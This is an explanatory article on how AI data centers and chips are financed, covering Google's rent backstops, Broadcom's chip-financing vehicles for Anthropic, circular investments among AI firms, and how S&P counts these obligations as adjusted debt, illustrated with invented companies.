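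A Texas project may be larger. MediaPost's *Google To Guarantee Billions For Anthropic's Lease Of Data Centers* (2026) reported on 31 July that banks would lend $15 billion to Nexus Data Centers, a private developer, with Google guaranteeing Anthropic's lease. The same day, 观点新媒体's *Anthropic数据中心拟获150亿美元银团贷款 谷歌提供有限担保* (2026) described the loan as still under negotiation and Google's guarantee as limited. The loan would pay for a data center campus and a power plant.

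Besides warrants, Google has a commercial reason to help. It designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and wants customers to choose them over Nvidia's. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) describes the guarantees as a way to sell these chips, and Anthropic will use TPUs at all five Fluidstack sites. Google is also one of Anthropic's earliest investors. Other large companies support neoclouds through purchases and investments. Microsoft has agreed to buy about $60 billion of computing power from CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale, according to Capacity, and Nvidia has invested in all three.

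Google's backstops grew from $6.5 billion at the end of September 2025, by Dina's account, to $16.9 billion three months later. Sean (2026), in *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*, reports that they had reached $48.0 billion by 30 September 2026. Most of this year's increase came in the first half, and the third quarter added only about $4 billion. But Alphabet had also promised another $27.7 billion of backstops that it had not yet put in place, including $10 billion for Crux AI, a computing venture in which it holds a minority stake alongside the investment firm Blackstone.

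### A large maximum and a small liability

Suppose an invented hyperscaler, Cedar, guarantees $3 billion of rent for an invented neocloud, Dogwood. Cedar estimates a 5% chance that Dogwood will default, and assumes that it would then have to pay the full $3 billion and recover nothing. Leaving interest aside, the expected cost is

0.05 × $3 billion = $150 million

Cedar is not the tenant, so it would normally record the guarantee at fair value from the start, here about $150 million. The figure would probably be somewhat higher, since anyone taking on the risk would want to be paid for the uncertainty. Cedar's balance sheet therefore shows about one-twentieth of the $3 billion it could have to pay, and a note discloses that maximum.

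The $150 million is a reasonable average, but under these assumptions Cedar will pay either nothing or $3 billion. For a lender judging whether Cedar could survive a bad year, the figure in the note is at least as important as the one on the balance sheet.

Even so, $150 million is a better warning than the zero that Meta recorded for its Hyperion RVG.

Alphabet accounts for its data center backstops as credit derivatives rather than ordinary guarantees. Credit derivatives are contracts whose value depends on whether somebody else pays. Alphabet keeps them on its balance sheet at their current fair value, so if a tenant's prospects worsen, the liability should rise and Alphabet's profit should fall before anyone defaults. The figures below for the end of 2025 and June 2026 come from Alphabet (2026), its second-quarter report.

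| | Maximum payment, in a note | Liability, on the balance sheet | Liability as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar's invented guarantee | $3 billion | $150 million | 5% |
| Alphabet's backstops, 31 December 2025 | $16.9 billion | $69 million | 0.4% |
| Alphabet's backstops, 30 June 2026 | $43.8 billion | $815 million | 1.9% |

The liability grew almost twelvefold in six months, while the maximum did not quite triple. Alphabet recorded only $77 million of losses on the backstops in that period, so most of the $746 million increase probably came from new agreements rather than from growing worry about its tenants. The new agreements seem to have been costlier or riskier than the earlier ones.

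It is hard to judge whether 1.9% is enough. A default might cost Alphabet much less than the maximum, because it can take over the lease and use the building or sublet it. Alphabet values the backstops with models that weight outcomes by their probability, and some of the inputs are its own estimates rather than market prices. A liability of 1.9% could reflect roughly a 2% chance of losing the maximum or a 19% chance of losing a tenth of it, so the liability could be small even if the tenants are quite likely to fail.

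Alphabet could have supported Fluidstack by renting the Lake Mariner buildings itself and subletting them. With the $6.7 billion of rent spread evenly over ten years and discounted at 5%, it would have recorded a lease liability of about $5.2 billion when the buildings opened. At the June average of 1.9%, a $3.2 billion backstop adds about $60 million to its liabilities. The lease would carry more risk, because a tenant owes all the rent and the backstop has a lower limit, but the difference on the balance sheet is far larger than the difference in risk.

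The developers' own borrowing stays off Alphabet's balance sheet too. Alphabet concluded that it does not direct the activities that matter most to the data center companies it supports, so it does not consolidate them. Meta applied the same test to Hyperion, though Alphabet's position seems easier to defend where a second company builds the data center and a third occupies it.

Alphabet treats a separate group of backstops as ordinary financial guarantees. They help other companies order slow-to-make equipment for power projects that will later supply Alphabet. The most Alphabet could have to pay under these guarantees was $5.7 billion at the end of 2025, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its annual accounts. That maximum was $7.6 billion in June 2026 and, by Sean's count, $22.8 billion in September. Alphabet described the guarantees' fair value as "not material" both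 at the end of 2025 and in June 2026.

All these totals are public, so the backstops are not completely hidden. The individual deals are harder to see because, as Sean points out, Alphabet does not name the developers or tenants it covers. The limits in the three Fluidstack deals above add up to $5.9 billion, about an eighth of the September total for data centers. Readers have to search the developers' own disclosures to identify more of the rest, and a private company such as Nexus may publish very little.

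### When the guarantor would have to pay

The first argument for these guarantees is that they lower borrowing costs. Suppose lenders would charge a developer 9% on $3 billion of debt backed only by Dogwood's promise, but 6% if Cedar guaranteed that promise. The guarantee would save the developer $90 million a year. After two years, the savings would total $180 million, more than the $150 million Cedar expects the guarantee to cost.

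Some of this saving may not be real. Lenders may demand three extra percentage points simply because they think Dogwood is more likely to fail than Cedar. The guarantee moves that risk to Cedar without removing it, so there is a real gain only if Cedar can bear the risk at a lower cost than the lenders can.

Google is arguably better placed than a bank to take over a data center when a tenant fails. A bank would have to find a new tenant, whereas Google runs data centers and could fill the building with its own chips. It also wants more space. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had signed $130.5 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Sean. While computing power is scarce, the right to take over a finished building could be valuable. Alphabet can also end some backstops by making a termination payment, and its maximum exposure falls as the tenants pay their rent.

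As with an RVG, a claim is most likely when the building is worth least. If Dogwood fails because of bad management during a boom, Cedar takes over the building, uses it and loses almost nothing. But if customers no longer want so much computing power and Dogwood fails as a result, Cedar has to pay for a building it probably doesn't need either. If it can sublet the space for only a third of the rent, it loses $2 billion of the $3 billion it guaranteed.

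Guaranteeing many tenants reduces the risk of a very large loss only if the tenants have different reasons to fail. Ten guarantees like Cedar's have an expected cost of $1.5 billion whether or not the defaults are connected. If the defaults are independent, the chance that five or more tenants default is below one in 10,000. But if all ten tenants depend on the same customer and fail together, Cedar has a 5% chance of owing $30 billion.

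Google's known backstops look like the second case, because the five sites in the June report all serve Anthropic through Fluidstack. If Anthropic needed much less computing power, Google could have to pay under several backstops while selling fewer chips and losing money on its Anthropic shares. TeraWulf's shares would probably fall too, reducing the value of any warrants Google still held. The DESK reports that S&P assesses guarantees case by case, which suggests S&P recognizes that they differ a great deal.

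Alphabet could pay even a very large claim. Its operations brought in $127.1 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, so the full $48 billion would equal less than four months of that cash. It would also pay much of the bill gradually, as rent on the leases it took over. But Alphabet spent $132.0 billion on capital investment in the same nine months, more than its operations brought in. Unless it cut that spending, it would have to cover the guarantees from savings, new shares or more borrowing.

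## Purchase contracts, chip loans and shareholdings between AI companies

Google's backstops are one of several ways in which AI companies depend on each other's money. S&P's outlook of September 2026, as summarized by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, also lists take-or-pay contracts, power purchase agreements, chip financing and direct shareholdings. Only some of these create debt, and lenders often rely on the credit of a company other than the borrower. Anthropic appears in many of the examples below because, before selling shares to the public in November 2026, it had to publish a prospectus describing contracts that a private company can keep confidential.

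### Borrowing against a promise to buy

Dogwood, the invented neocloud, wants to buy $6 billion of chips with a five-year loan at 9%. Each year it would have to pay about $1.54 billion to its lenders and another $300 million for electricity, rent and staff. If Cedar, the invented hyperscaler, signs a take-or-pay contract for $2 billion of computing power a year over the same five years, Dogwood can cover its costs and keep about $160 million a year. If Cedar instead paid only for the computing power it used, and used 80% of it, Dogwood would fall about $240 million short each year and would probably default.

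Dogwood is the borrower, but its lenders are relying on Cedar. In 2024, CoreWeave arranged a similar loan of up to $7.5 billion from a group led by Blackstone. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's guide, *Financing the AI Infrastructure Boom*, the lenders took both CoreWeave's chips and its customer contracts as security, and interest averaged about 11%. The chips were losing market value quickly by the time repayments began in January 2026, so the contracts became the more important part of the security. The contracts have grown since then. Capacity reports that Meta's contracts are worth $35.2 billion with CoreWeave and up to $27 billion with Nebius.

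Dogwood's balance sheet shows the $6 billion loan. Cedar's balance sheet depends on whether the contract contains a lease. Under US rules, it contains one if Cedar controls the use of an identified asset. This means Cedar gets nearly all the benefit from particular equipment and decides how and for what purpose to use it. If Dogwood sets aside a hall of servers and lets Cedar run whatever it likes on them, that is probably a lease. If Dogwood only has to deliver a certain amount of computing power, and could practically and profitably supply it from other machines, Cedar is buying a service.

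If the contract counted as a lease, Cedar would report a liability of about $8.7 billion on its balance sheet once the servers were ready. That figure is five annual payments of $2 billion discounted at 5%, assuming the whole price is rent. If the contract counted as a service, Cedar would report no liability for future years' payments. It would record an expense of $2 billion a year and, if the remaining payments were large enough to matter, describe them in its notes as a purchase commitment. Cedar would pay the same cash either way, but whether it reports the $8.7 billion liability can depend on a clause about who may swap the servers.

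Capacity reports that Microsoft signed its neocloud contracts partly because it can book them as operating expenses over their lifetime instead of as capital spending. That accounting treatment would fit a service contract. It also means that Microsoft's capital spending understates how much computing power it is paying for, which makes comparisons between the hyperscalers less reliable.

Hyperscalers also receive such promises. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised minimum payments to three cloud companies, even if it doesn't use their capacity. Google's minimum is $121.3 billion, Amazon's is $110.0 billion and Microsoft's is $44.9 billion. But Anthropic pays only as the three companies deliver the capacity, so, as with many data center leases, they receive nothing for any part they fail to finish.

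Some contracts commit the buyer to much less than their headline value. InterCapital, an investment firm, listed a contract under which Anthropic would pay SpaceX up to $45 billion through May 2029. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, part of a newsletter series that predates the public prospectus, that contract allowed termination on ninety days' notice. If Anthropic paid at an even rate over three years, its payments for ninety days would come to less than $4 billion. The same newsletter found that CoreWeave had announced a multi-year deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release but not in any of its filings with the US market regulator.

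Power purchase agreements work much like take-or-pay contracts. A developer borrows to build a power plant, and a technology company promises to buy the electricity for many years at an agreed price. The developer reports the loan, while the buyer usually describes its promise in the notes, though a contract that gives the buyer control of a particular plant can count as a lease.

The main difference is how long the commitment lasts. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's power terms run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. At $60 per megawatt-hour, one gigawatt of continuous power costs about $526 million a year, or $10.5 billion over 20 years. But a buyer that no longer needs the electricity can often resell it, which is harder to do with five-year-old chips. If the market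 price had fallen to $40, the buyer would lose about $175 million a year, a third of what it had agreed to pay.

### Loans to buy chips

S&P Global's rule of thumb is that companies spend three dollars on equipment, including chips and cooling, for each dollar they spend on a data center building. A $10 billion building would need about $30 billion of equipment.

In chip financing, an SPV borrows money, buys chips and rents them to an AI company, so the AI company doesn't have to raise the purchase price itself. In the first half of 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged such a deal for Anthropic, using Google's TPUs. Before the deal closed, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* put the total at roughly $36 billion, with about $31 billion in senior notes (classes A1 and A2) and $4.5 billion in junior notes. Senior lenders have the first claim on the rent and the chips.

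On 9 June, Apollo announced the $35 billion deal together with Blackstone and Broadcom, the chip company that develops TPUs with Google (Apollo, 2026). The deal has since closed, and Cape Fear Advisors describes an SPV that has bought the chips and carries about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. The three companies did not mention a guarantee in their announcement.

According to Quartz (2026), Broadcom would have to pay if Anthropic stopped paying rent and the sale of the chips raised too little to repay the A1 and A2 notes. Broadcom would then cover the shortfall, much as Meta would under its RVG. For example, if the SPV still owed its senior lenders $20 billion when Anthropic stopped paying, and the chips sold for $8 billion, Broadcom would pay $12 billion and the junior lenders would get nothing from the sale.

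The companies' accounts would normally show the deal like this:

| Company | Role | What its accounts show |
|---|---|---|
| The SPV | Buys the chips and rents them out | Chips, and about $35 billion of debt |
| Anthropic | Rents the chips | A note at first, then a lease liability when the chips are ready to use |
| Broadcom | Supplies the chips and guarantees the senior debt | Sales revenue, an estimated value for the guarantee, and its maximum in a note |
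| Apollo and other lenders | Lend to the SPV | Loans, as assets |

Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* points out that each company correctly reports its own interest, and that a reader has to combine the reports to see the whole arrangement.

The chips are for data centers that Fluidstack runs, which Augment says are in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. The five Fluidstack sites where Google backstops the rent on the buildings are in the same states. Google and Broadcom are therefore probably backing the same sites, Google for the buildings and Broadcom for the chips, and both depend on Anthropic continuing to pay.

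In August, The Next Web's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of talks on a bigger deal, with $60 billion to $70 billion of senior debt and about $30 billion of junior debt. The report led to headlines about Broadcom's plan for $100 billion of off-balance-sheet debt. These were misleading in one respect, because an SPV would borrow the money and Broadcom would guarantee only part of it.

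The deal also turned out smaller. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), published on 26 October, describes an SPV with $63 billion of committed financing to buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. Deliveries should start in 2027. Broadcom guarantees the value of the equipment up to the amount of the senior loans, but it didn't announce how large those are. The proportions in the June deal and the August reports would put them somewhere between $40 billion and $55 billion. (The June and October deals together come to $98 billion. That is close to the August figure only by coincidence, since the talks in August concerned the new deal alone.)

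Broadcom has also agreed to lend to Anthropic directly. KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* (2026), a Reuters story based on the prospectus, reports that Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of TPU capacity. It can borrow up to $42 billion, about a third of that, by issuing convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion, unless the lender had exchanged the notes for shares.

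The $42 billion loan becomes ordinary Anthropic debt once the company draws the money, and Anthropic did not expect to issue any notes before its shares were listed. Anthropic might not be able to rely on the loan in a crisis. It warned investors that certain defaults could make a large part of its rent due immediately and limit its use of the loan to pay that rent.

If Anthropic failed, Broadcom could lose the money it had lent, owe payments under two guarantees and lose the company it expects to be its largest computing-chip customer in 2027. Newsquawk quotes S&P as calling the June guarantee a "debt-like obligation" that would have a "modestly negative impact" on Broadcom's credit. The same summary suggests that Broadcom could eventually guarantee deals for $700 billion of chips. That figure appears to be $35 billion per gigawatt multiplied by the twenty gigawatts that Broadcom and its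 partners hope to finance. Broadcom's guarantees cover only part of the chips' price.

Broadcom is not one of S&P's six hyperscalers, so a count of their obligations would leave all of this out.

### Following a dollar round the loop

Amazon was due to hold 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7% after Anthropic's IPO, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). At the offering price of $83 a share, the two stakes were worth more than $300 billion, including a paper gain of roughly $260 billion, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. These shares generally carry no votes. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* records, and Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's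 cloud.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has similar ties. Capacity reports that it has committed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and that Nvidia has agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI is itself becoming one of the largest shareholders in AMD, whose chips it buys.

To see how such a loop affects the accounts, suppose Cedar pays one dollar for new shares in Elm, an invented AI company. Elm spends the dollar on Cedar's computing power, which costs Cedar 60 cents to provide.

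| Step | Cedar's cash | Cedar's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar buys shares in Elm | −$1.00 | $0 |
| Elm pays Cedar for computing power | +$1.00 | +$1.00 |
| Cedar pays for chips, electricity and staff | −$0.60 | −$0.60 |
| Total so far | −$0.60 | +$0.40 |
| Elm fails and its shares become worthless | $0 | −$1.00 |
| Final total | −$0.60 | −$0.60 |

Before Elm fails, Cedar reports a dollar of sales and 40 cents of profit, and records its Elm shares at a dollar, but it has 60 cents less cash. The loop creates no money, but it lets Cedar report a profit before it has to report a loss on Elm's failure. If Elm instead uses the computing power to earn two dollars from customers outside the loop, Elm's shares may be worth more than Cedar paid, and Cedar's early profit was justified.

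Neither company in this example has borrowed anything. Elm does not have to return the dollar, so Cedar bears equity risk, the risk that its shares in Elm lose value. Cedar also bears concentration risk if Elm accounts for a large share of its sales. Neither risk obliges Cedar to pay anyone. Debt can arise when the companies commit to further payments. If Elm signs a take-or-pay contract for another five dollars, and Cedar borrows three dollars to build the data center, Cedar has to repay the three dollars even if Elm fails.

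Anthropic has promised to spend much more with Amazon than Amazon has agreed to invest in it. Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025. In April 2026 it added $5 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached certain milestones. If Anthropic received all $25 billion of the new money and spent it with Amazon, that would cover about 23% of the $110.0 billion minimum in its contract. Microsoft's investment of up to $5 billion would cover about 11% of what Anthropic owes it. Anthropic has to get the rest from customers, lenders or other investors.

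The undrawn investments are also promises to pay, but they carry a different risk from a guarantee. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Google would therefore have to pay that money if Anthropic was doing well, but would have to pay under a backstop if the tenant was in trouble. It is unlikely to have to pay both, so adding the two amounts together would overstate its likely payments.

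### Does circular financing inflate demand?

S&P was worried about these circular deals well before October 2026. *S&P: AI Spending Balloons Despite Bubble Concerns* (Wilson, 2025) summarized a report by the S&P analyst Christian Frank, who thought the investments connecting OpenAI, Nvidia, CoreWeave, Microsoft and Oracle could be creating artificial demand. OpenAI, at the center of these investments, had made deals worth hundreds of billions of dollars, while its revenue was reportedly still in the tens of billions.

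Supplier finance raises demand for chips, which is why suppliers offer it. Anthropic could not order so many TPUs if it had to pay for them from its own cash. The dispute is about whether people and businesses outside these financing arrangements will eventually pay enough for AI to cover those orders.

Defenders of the AI deals can point out that suppliers have long financed their customers. Carmakers lend to people who buy their cars, and few would call those sales artificial. Capacity reports that supporters also argue that advanced chips are scarce and data centers very expensive, so buyers combine finance with a long-term order to secure their supply. According to SiliconANGLE, Broadcom's chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, made a similar case to investors, saying Broadcom was helping two leading AI companies pay for large early investments that the cash from their businesses could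 not yet cover.

The comparison with carmakers is limited because a carmaker lends to a very large number of buyers, most of whom keep paying in a recession, while Broadcom is backing only two companies. trend.at's *Broadcom leiht Anthropic Milliarden für Chips* (2026) reports that Anthropic would provide about a third of Broadcom's AI revenue in 2027, or roughly $38 billion on Broadcom's forecast of $115 billion. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that the financing looked like "quite a concentrated bet right now on two companies". A less comforting precedent than car loans is the late 1990s, when makers of telephone equipment such as Lucent lent heavily to young telecom companies and lost money when many of them failed.

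Some of the critics' better evidence comes from Nvidia's dealings. According to trend.at, Nvidia buys stakes in cloud companies and also rents their unused computing capacity. A neocloud's sales to its own chip supplier are weak evidence of demand from other customers. Nvidia was also reportedly negotiating a $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI, which would be more than five times Alphabet's total data center backstops in September.

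Anthropic's published accounts allow a more direct test of the charge that suppliers' money is being recycled. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. At least half of that spending therefore had to come from investors or lenders, several of whom were also suppliers, so the charge had merit at the time. A year later, the same costs were 55% of revenue.

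Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports costs from the prospectus that are hard to reconcile with that percentage. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, which together equal 74% of the half-year's revenue of $16.28 billion. On either figure, Anthropic's revenue exceeded its spending on computing power, before salaries and other costs.

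Most of that revenue also seems to come from outside the loop. About 80% came from business customers who pay based on usage. Some buy through Amazon or Google, which resell Anthropic's models, but the final customer is still a business that chose to pay for AI. Revenue was fourteen times what it had been a year earlier. That is strong evidence that demand for Anthropic's models is real, but not that demand for OpenAI's is equally strong or that either company will need everything it has ordered.

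The orders depend on much more growth. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations running to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due within a year, more than twice Anthropic's annual revenue at its average rate for the first half of 2026. Paying that may not be difficult for a company growing this fast. But Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of the total to fall due before the end of 2030, which leaves an average of about $117 billion a year after the first twelve months. To keep computing costs at 55% of revenue, it would need about $213 billion in revenue a year.

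Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic itself has. Many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, Kahn reports, and Anthropic has begun to offer lower prices to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, which would pay for roughly eight weeks of the computing power and leases due in the year from October.

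## How rating agencies count debt-like obligations

Rating agencies calculate adjusted debt so that credit ratings depend less on accounting details, such as who may swap the servers in Cedar's contract with Dogwood. The fullest public account of S&P Global Ratings' method is its *Corporate Methodology* (2019), which it still refers to in newer guidance for individual industries.

### From reported debt to adjusted debt

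S&P starts with the borrowing in a company's accounts, subtracts cash the company could easily use, and adds obligations that behave like debt:

adjusted debt = reported debt − accessible cash + leases + guarantees + other debt-like obligations

Take Fir, an invented hyperscaler with EBITDA of $50 billion a year.

| Item | Fir | How S&P decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reported debt | $150 billion | From the accounts |
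| Accessible cash | −$40 billion | Routine, with exceptions |
| Lease liabilities | +$80 billion | Routine, from the accounts |
| Extra for leases with artificially short terms | +$5 billion | Case by case |
| Guarantees of other companies' debts | +$10 billion | Routine, but the amount is a judgment |
| Take-or-pay contracts | +$5 billion | Case by case |
| **Adjusted debt** | **$210 billion** | |

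Fir's reported debt is 3.0 times its EBITDA, and its adjusted debt is 4.2 times. (The full calculation has other items, such as pension shortfalls, that matter less for data centers.)

S&P makes the routine adjustments for every company where the amounts are large enough to matter. In rare cases, it also adds an unusual obligation to debt, such as the likely cost of a lawsuit. If the obligation's timing or size is too uncertain, S&P may leave it out of the debt figure and account for the risk elsewhere in the rating.

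S&P subtracts cash because a company could use it to repay debt at short notice. It doesn't subtract cash that is stuck in a subsidiary or set aside for someone else, and it generally subtracts none for companies with weak businesses or private equity owners. A hyperscaler therefore adds as much to its adjusted debt when it pays for a data center from its savings as when it borrows the money. Selling shares raises cash, so Alphabet's $85 billion program of share sales, which Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *S&P, maxi investimenti peseranno sui bilanci delle Big Tech Usa nel 2027* mentions, lowers its adjusted debt until it spends the money.

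### Where S&P uses judgment

S&P usually accepts the lease liability on a company's balance sheet, but it can raise the figure if the lease term looks artificially short for how the company will use the building. In guidance published alongside the 2019 method, S&P gives a rule of thumb that the liability should be at least three times the next year's rent.

That rule would add little to the reported liability for a four-year data center lease. Birch, which pays $1 billion a year, reports a liability of $3.5 billion on opening day, so the rule would not raise it. A year later the liability is about $2.7 billion, and S&P might raise it to $3 billion. But S&P's analysts can go well beyond the rule. If they counted eight years of Birch's rent, as they reportedly plan to do for Meta's Louisiana campus, the liability on opening day would be $6.2 billion.

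Leases that have not yet commenced are harder to fit into the method. The 2019 text covers commitments for assets the company already benefits from, and a tenant gets no benefit from a building it has not received. Moody's wrote in February that it would include such leases in its own measure of adjusted debt once they commenced. But ratings also depend on forecasts, and an agency can add a lease to its debt forecast for the year it expects the tenant to move in.

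This is probably how S&P treated the $260 billion of future leases it counted for Oracle. Ranganathan's August 2026 Reuters analysis, *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*, gives Oracle's reported debt as $129.5 billion, or about 4.3 times EBITDA. Adding the whole $260 billion at once would have raised the ratio to about 13, but S&P's forecast peaked at 4.4, so S&P must be adding the leases gradually, at present value, or both.

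S&P treats guarantees more strictly than accounting rules do. It typically adds the full guaranteed amount to a company's debt, even if default is unlikely. It adds less if it thinks the company would recover some of the money, and nothing if the business receiving the guarantee is rated BBB- or higher. Most neoclouds lack such a rating, so S&P would start by counting the maximum payment under a Google backstop. On its June balance sheet, Alphabet valued its data center backstops at 1.9% of that maximum.

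S&P can then reduce the figure because Google could use or sublet the buildings. Even the full $48.0 billion would probably add less than 0.3 to Alphabet's leverage ratio.

The exemption for investment-grade companies can make a guarantor's adjusted debt change abruptly. Suppose S&P rated Anthropic BB+, the highest junk rating. Alphabet's adjusted debt could then include Google's guarantees of Anthropic's rent in full. If S&P raised Anthropic one notch to BBB-, it could leave them all out, even though Google would have promised the same amount and Anthropic would be only slightly less likely to default.

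Purchase contracts mostly stay out of adjusted debt. S&P does not treat a promise to buy goods or services as debt while the seller still has to deliver them. Cedar's promise to Dogwood would probably stay out if Cedar paid only for computing power that Dogwood made available, even though Dogwood's lenders depend on that promise. S&P may include a take-or-pay contract if the buyer has to pay a minimum unconditionally. It counted $13 billion of such obligations for Oracle, mostly for electricity, according to PPC Land. It can also treat a service contract as a lease if it thinks the contract really is one, but it rarely does.

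### When more debt leads to a downgrade

S&P measures a company's leverage by dividing its adjusted debt by EBITDA, and publishes a level above which it might lower the company's rating. In the Financial Times article about S&P's late-summer report on the hyperscalers, Nangle puts this threshold at about 1 for Microsoft and 4.5 for Oracle.

Microsoft has the lower threshold because it has the higher rating. At a leverage of 1.2 it could lose its AAA rating and still be a much safer borrower than Oracle at 4.4. The thresholds also allow for differences between the companies' businesses, so two companies with the same leverage can have different ratings.

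Crossing a threshold does not automatically cause a downgrade. S&P Global Ratings combines its view of a company's finances with its view of the business, then considers six further factors. A committee decides the rating and may leave it unchanged if it expects leverage to fall again soon.

Hawthorn is an invented company that is larger than Fir and has little debt. If each company takes on one more guarantee, covering $30 billion of a junk-rated neocloud's rent, S&P adds the full $30 billion to that company's debt.

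| | Fir | Hawthorn |
|---|---|---|
| EBITDA | $50 billion | $200 billion |
| Adjusted debt | $210 billion | $60 billion |
| Leverage | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| Downgrade threshold | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Room for more debt | $15 billion | $140 billion |
| Leverage after the guarantee | 4.8 | 0.45 |

Fir's leverage exceeds its threshold, while Hawthorn could give three more guarantees of the same size and stay below its own. If S&P expected Fir to recover 60% of any payment, it would add only $12 billion to Fir's debt, and Fir's leverage would be 4.44, just under the threshold. Fir's rating could therefore depend on an estimate of what an empty data center would earn.

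The same arithmetic applies to the obligations Habib said S&P could not see. An unknown $30 billion guarantee at Hawthorn would make S&P's figures wrong but probably leave the rating unchanged. The same guarantee at Fir could mean the company's bonds have the wrong rating.

### The six companies' ratings

| Company | S&P rating | Position against its threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AAA | Well below about 1 |
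| Alphabet | AA+ | Most room of the six |
| Amazon | AA | Could pass its threshold in 2027 |
| Meta | AA-, negative outlook | Could pass 1.0 in 2027 |
| SpaceX | BBB+ | Investment grade, though S&P calls it an outlier |
| Oracle | BBB- | Forecast to peak at 4.4, against a limit of 4.5 |

Alphabet had the most room because its operations produce a lot of cash and its income comes from several businesses. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reports that S&P gave these reasons for both Alphabet and Microsoft. Alphabet is still under some strain. In 2026 it had its first quarter of negative free cash flow since it listed in 2004. But it began the AI boom with very little debt, and its share sales give it more cash to subtract from what it owes.

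Amazon's position looked tighter because it was spending more than its operations brought in. This reduces its cash and raises its adjusted debt, and S&P doesn't allow an AA-rated company much leverage before considering a downgrade. Nangle concluded from an S&P chart that Amazon would lose its AA rating by 2027 unless its earnings grew faster or its capital spending slowed, though he added that the rating committee might find reasons not to downgrade it. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn went further, presenting the downgrade as a risk that S&P itself had singled out.

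Losing the AA rating would probably cost Amazon little. In February 2026, Moody's rated it A1, equivalent to S&P's A+ and two notches below AA, though with a positive outlook.

SpaceX has a middling rating but plenty of cash. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI*, an opinion piece from September 2026, describes it as loss-making, with $94 billion of cash and $66 billion of liabilities. S&P would probably calculate no net debt at that point, but that could change quickly if SpaceX spends as heavily as S&P expects.

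By traditional measures, most of these companies can still carry their debt. KBRA, a smaller American rating agency, found that six of the seven AI companies it studied had leverage below 1.5 after counting leases. It also warned that their growing commitments were reducing their flexibility, and recommended separating fixed obligations from purchase commitments and contingent support. S&P's single figure for adjusted debt makes companies easier to compare, but it combines a bond that Fir must repay with a guarantee it may never have to honor.

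S&P does not appear to have changed any of the six ratings since Habib spoke in October, although it has given Meta's rating a negative outlook.

### Oracle's downgrade

S&P first warned Oracle in July 2025, when it gave the company a negative outlook, citing the pace of its AI spending. Oracle then still made most of its money from business software and databases, which customers tend to keep paying for. Its cloud infrastructure business, which rents out computing power, brought in 27% of revenue in the financial year that ended in May 2026. S&P expects that share to reach almost 60% by the 2028 financial year.

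In its June 2026 annual results, Oracle reported negative free cash flow and about $260 billion of leases that had not yet begun. It planned to spend $90 billion to $95 billion on capital investment over the next financial year, compared with the $60 billion S&P had forecast. S&P raised its forecast for that year's cash deficit from $24 billion to almost $42 billion. On 9 July it lowered Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB- and, according to PPC Land, admitted that it had underestimated how much the AI business would cost.

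S&P expected Oracle's leverage to be in the middle of the range between 4 and 5, above the old rating's threshold of 4 but below S&P's earlier forecast of 4.8. Oracle had improved the forecast by issuing $5 billion of preferred shares that convert into ordinary ones and by planning to sell another $20 billion of shares. Some customers had also begun paying in advance. S&P saw these steps as signs that Oracle wanted to keep an investment-grade rating, and it gave the new rating a stable outlook.

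S&P's biggest concern was OpenAI, which accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracted business. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle might still owe rent on huge data centers and have to find other tenants on worse terms. Andrew Chang, the S&P analyst who covers Oracle, told Ranganathan that Oracle's leases last 15 to 19 years while its customers sign for five years at most, which he called an "absolutely key risk".

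Those long leases also make Oracle look worse than a hyperscaler with short ones. When a 15-year lease begins, almost all the rent Oracle expects to pay counts as debt. Meta will initially record only four years' rent on its Louisiana buildings, though it may stay for twenty. Oracle is more committed, because it cannot leave after four years. But the difference in reported debt is probably greater than the difference in what the two companies will eventually pay.

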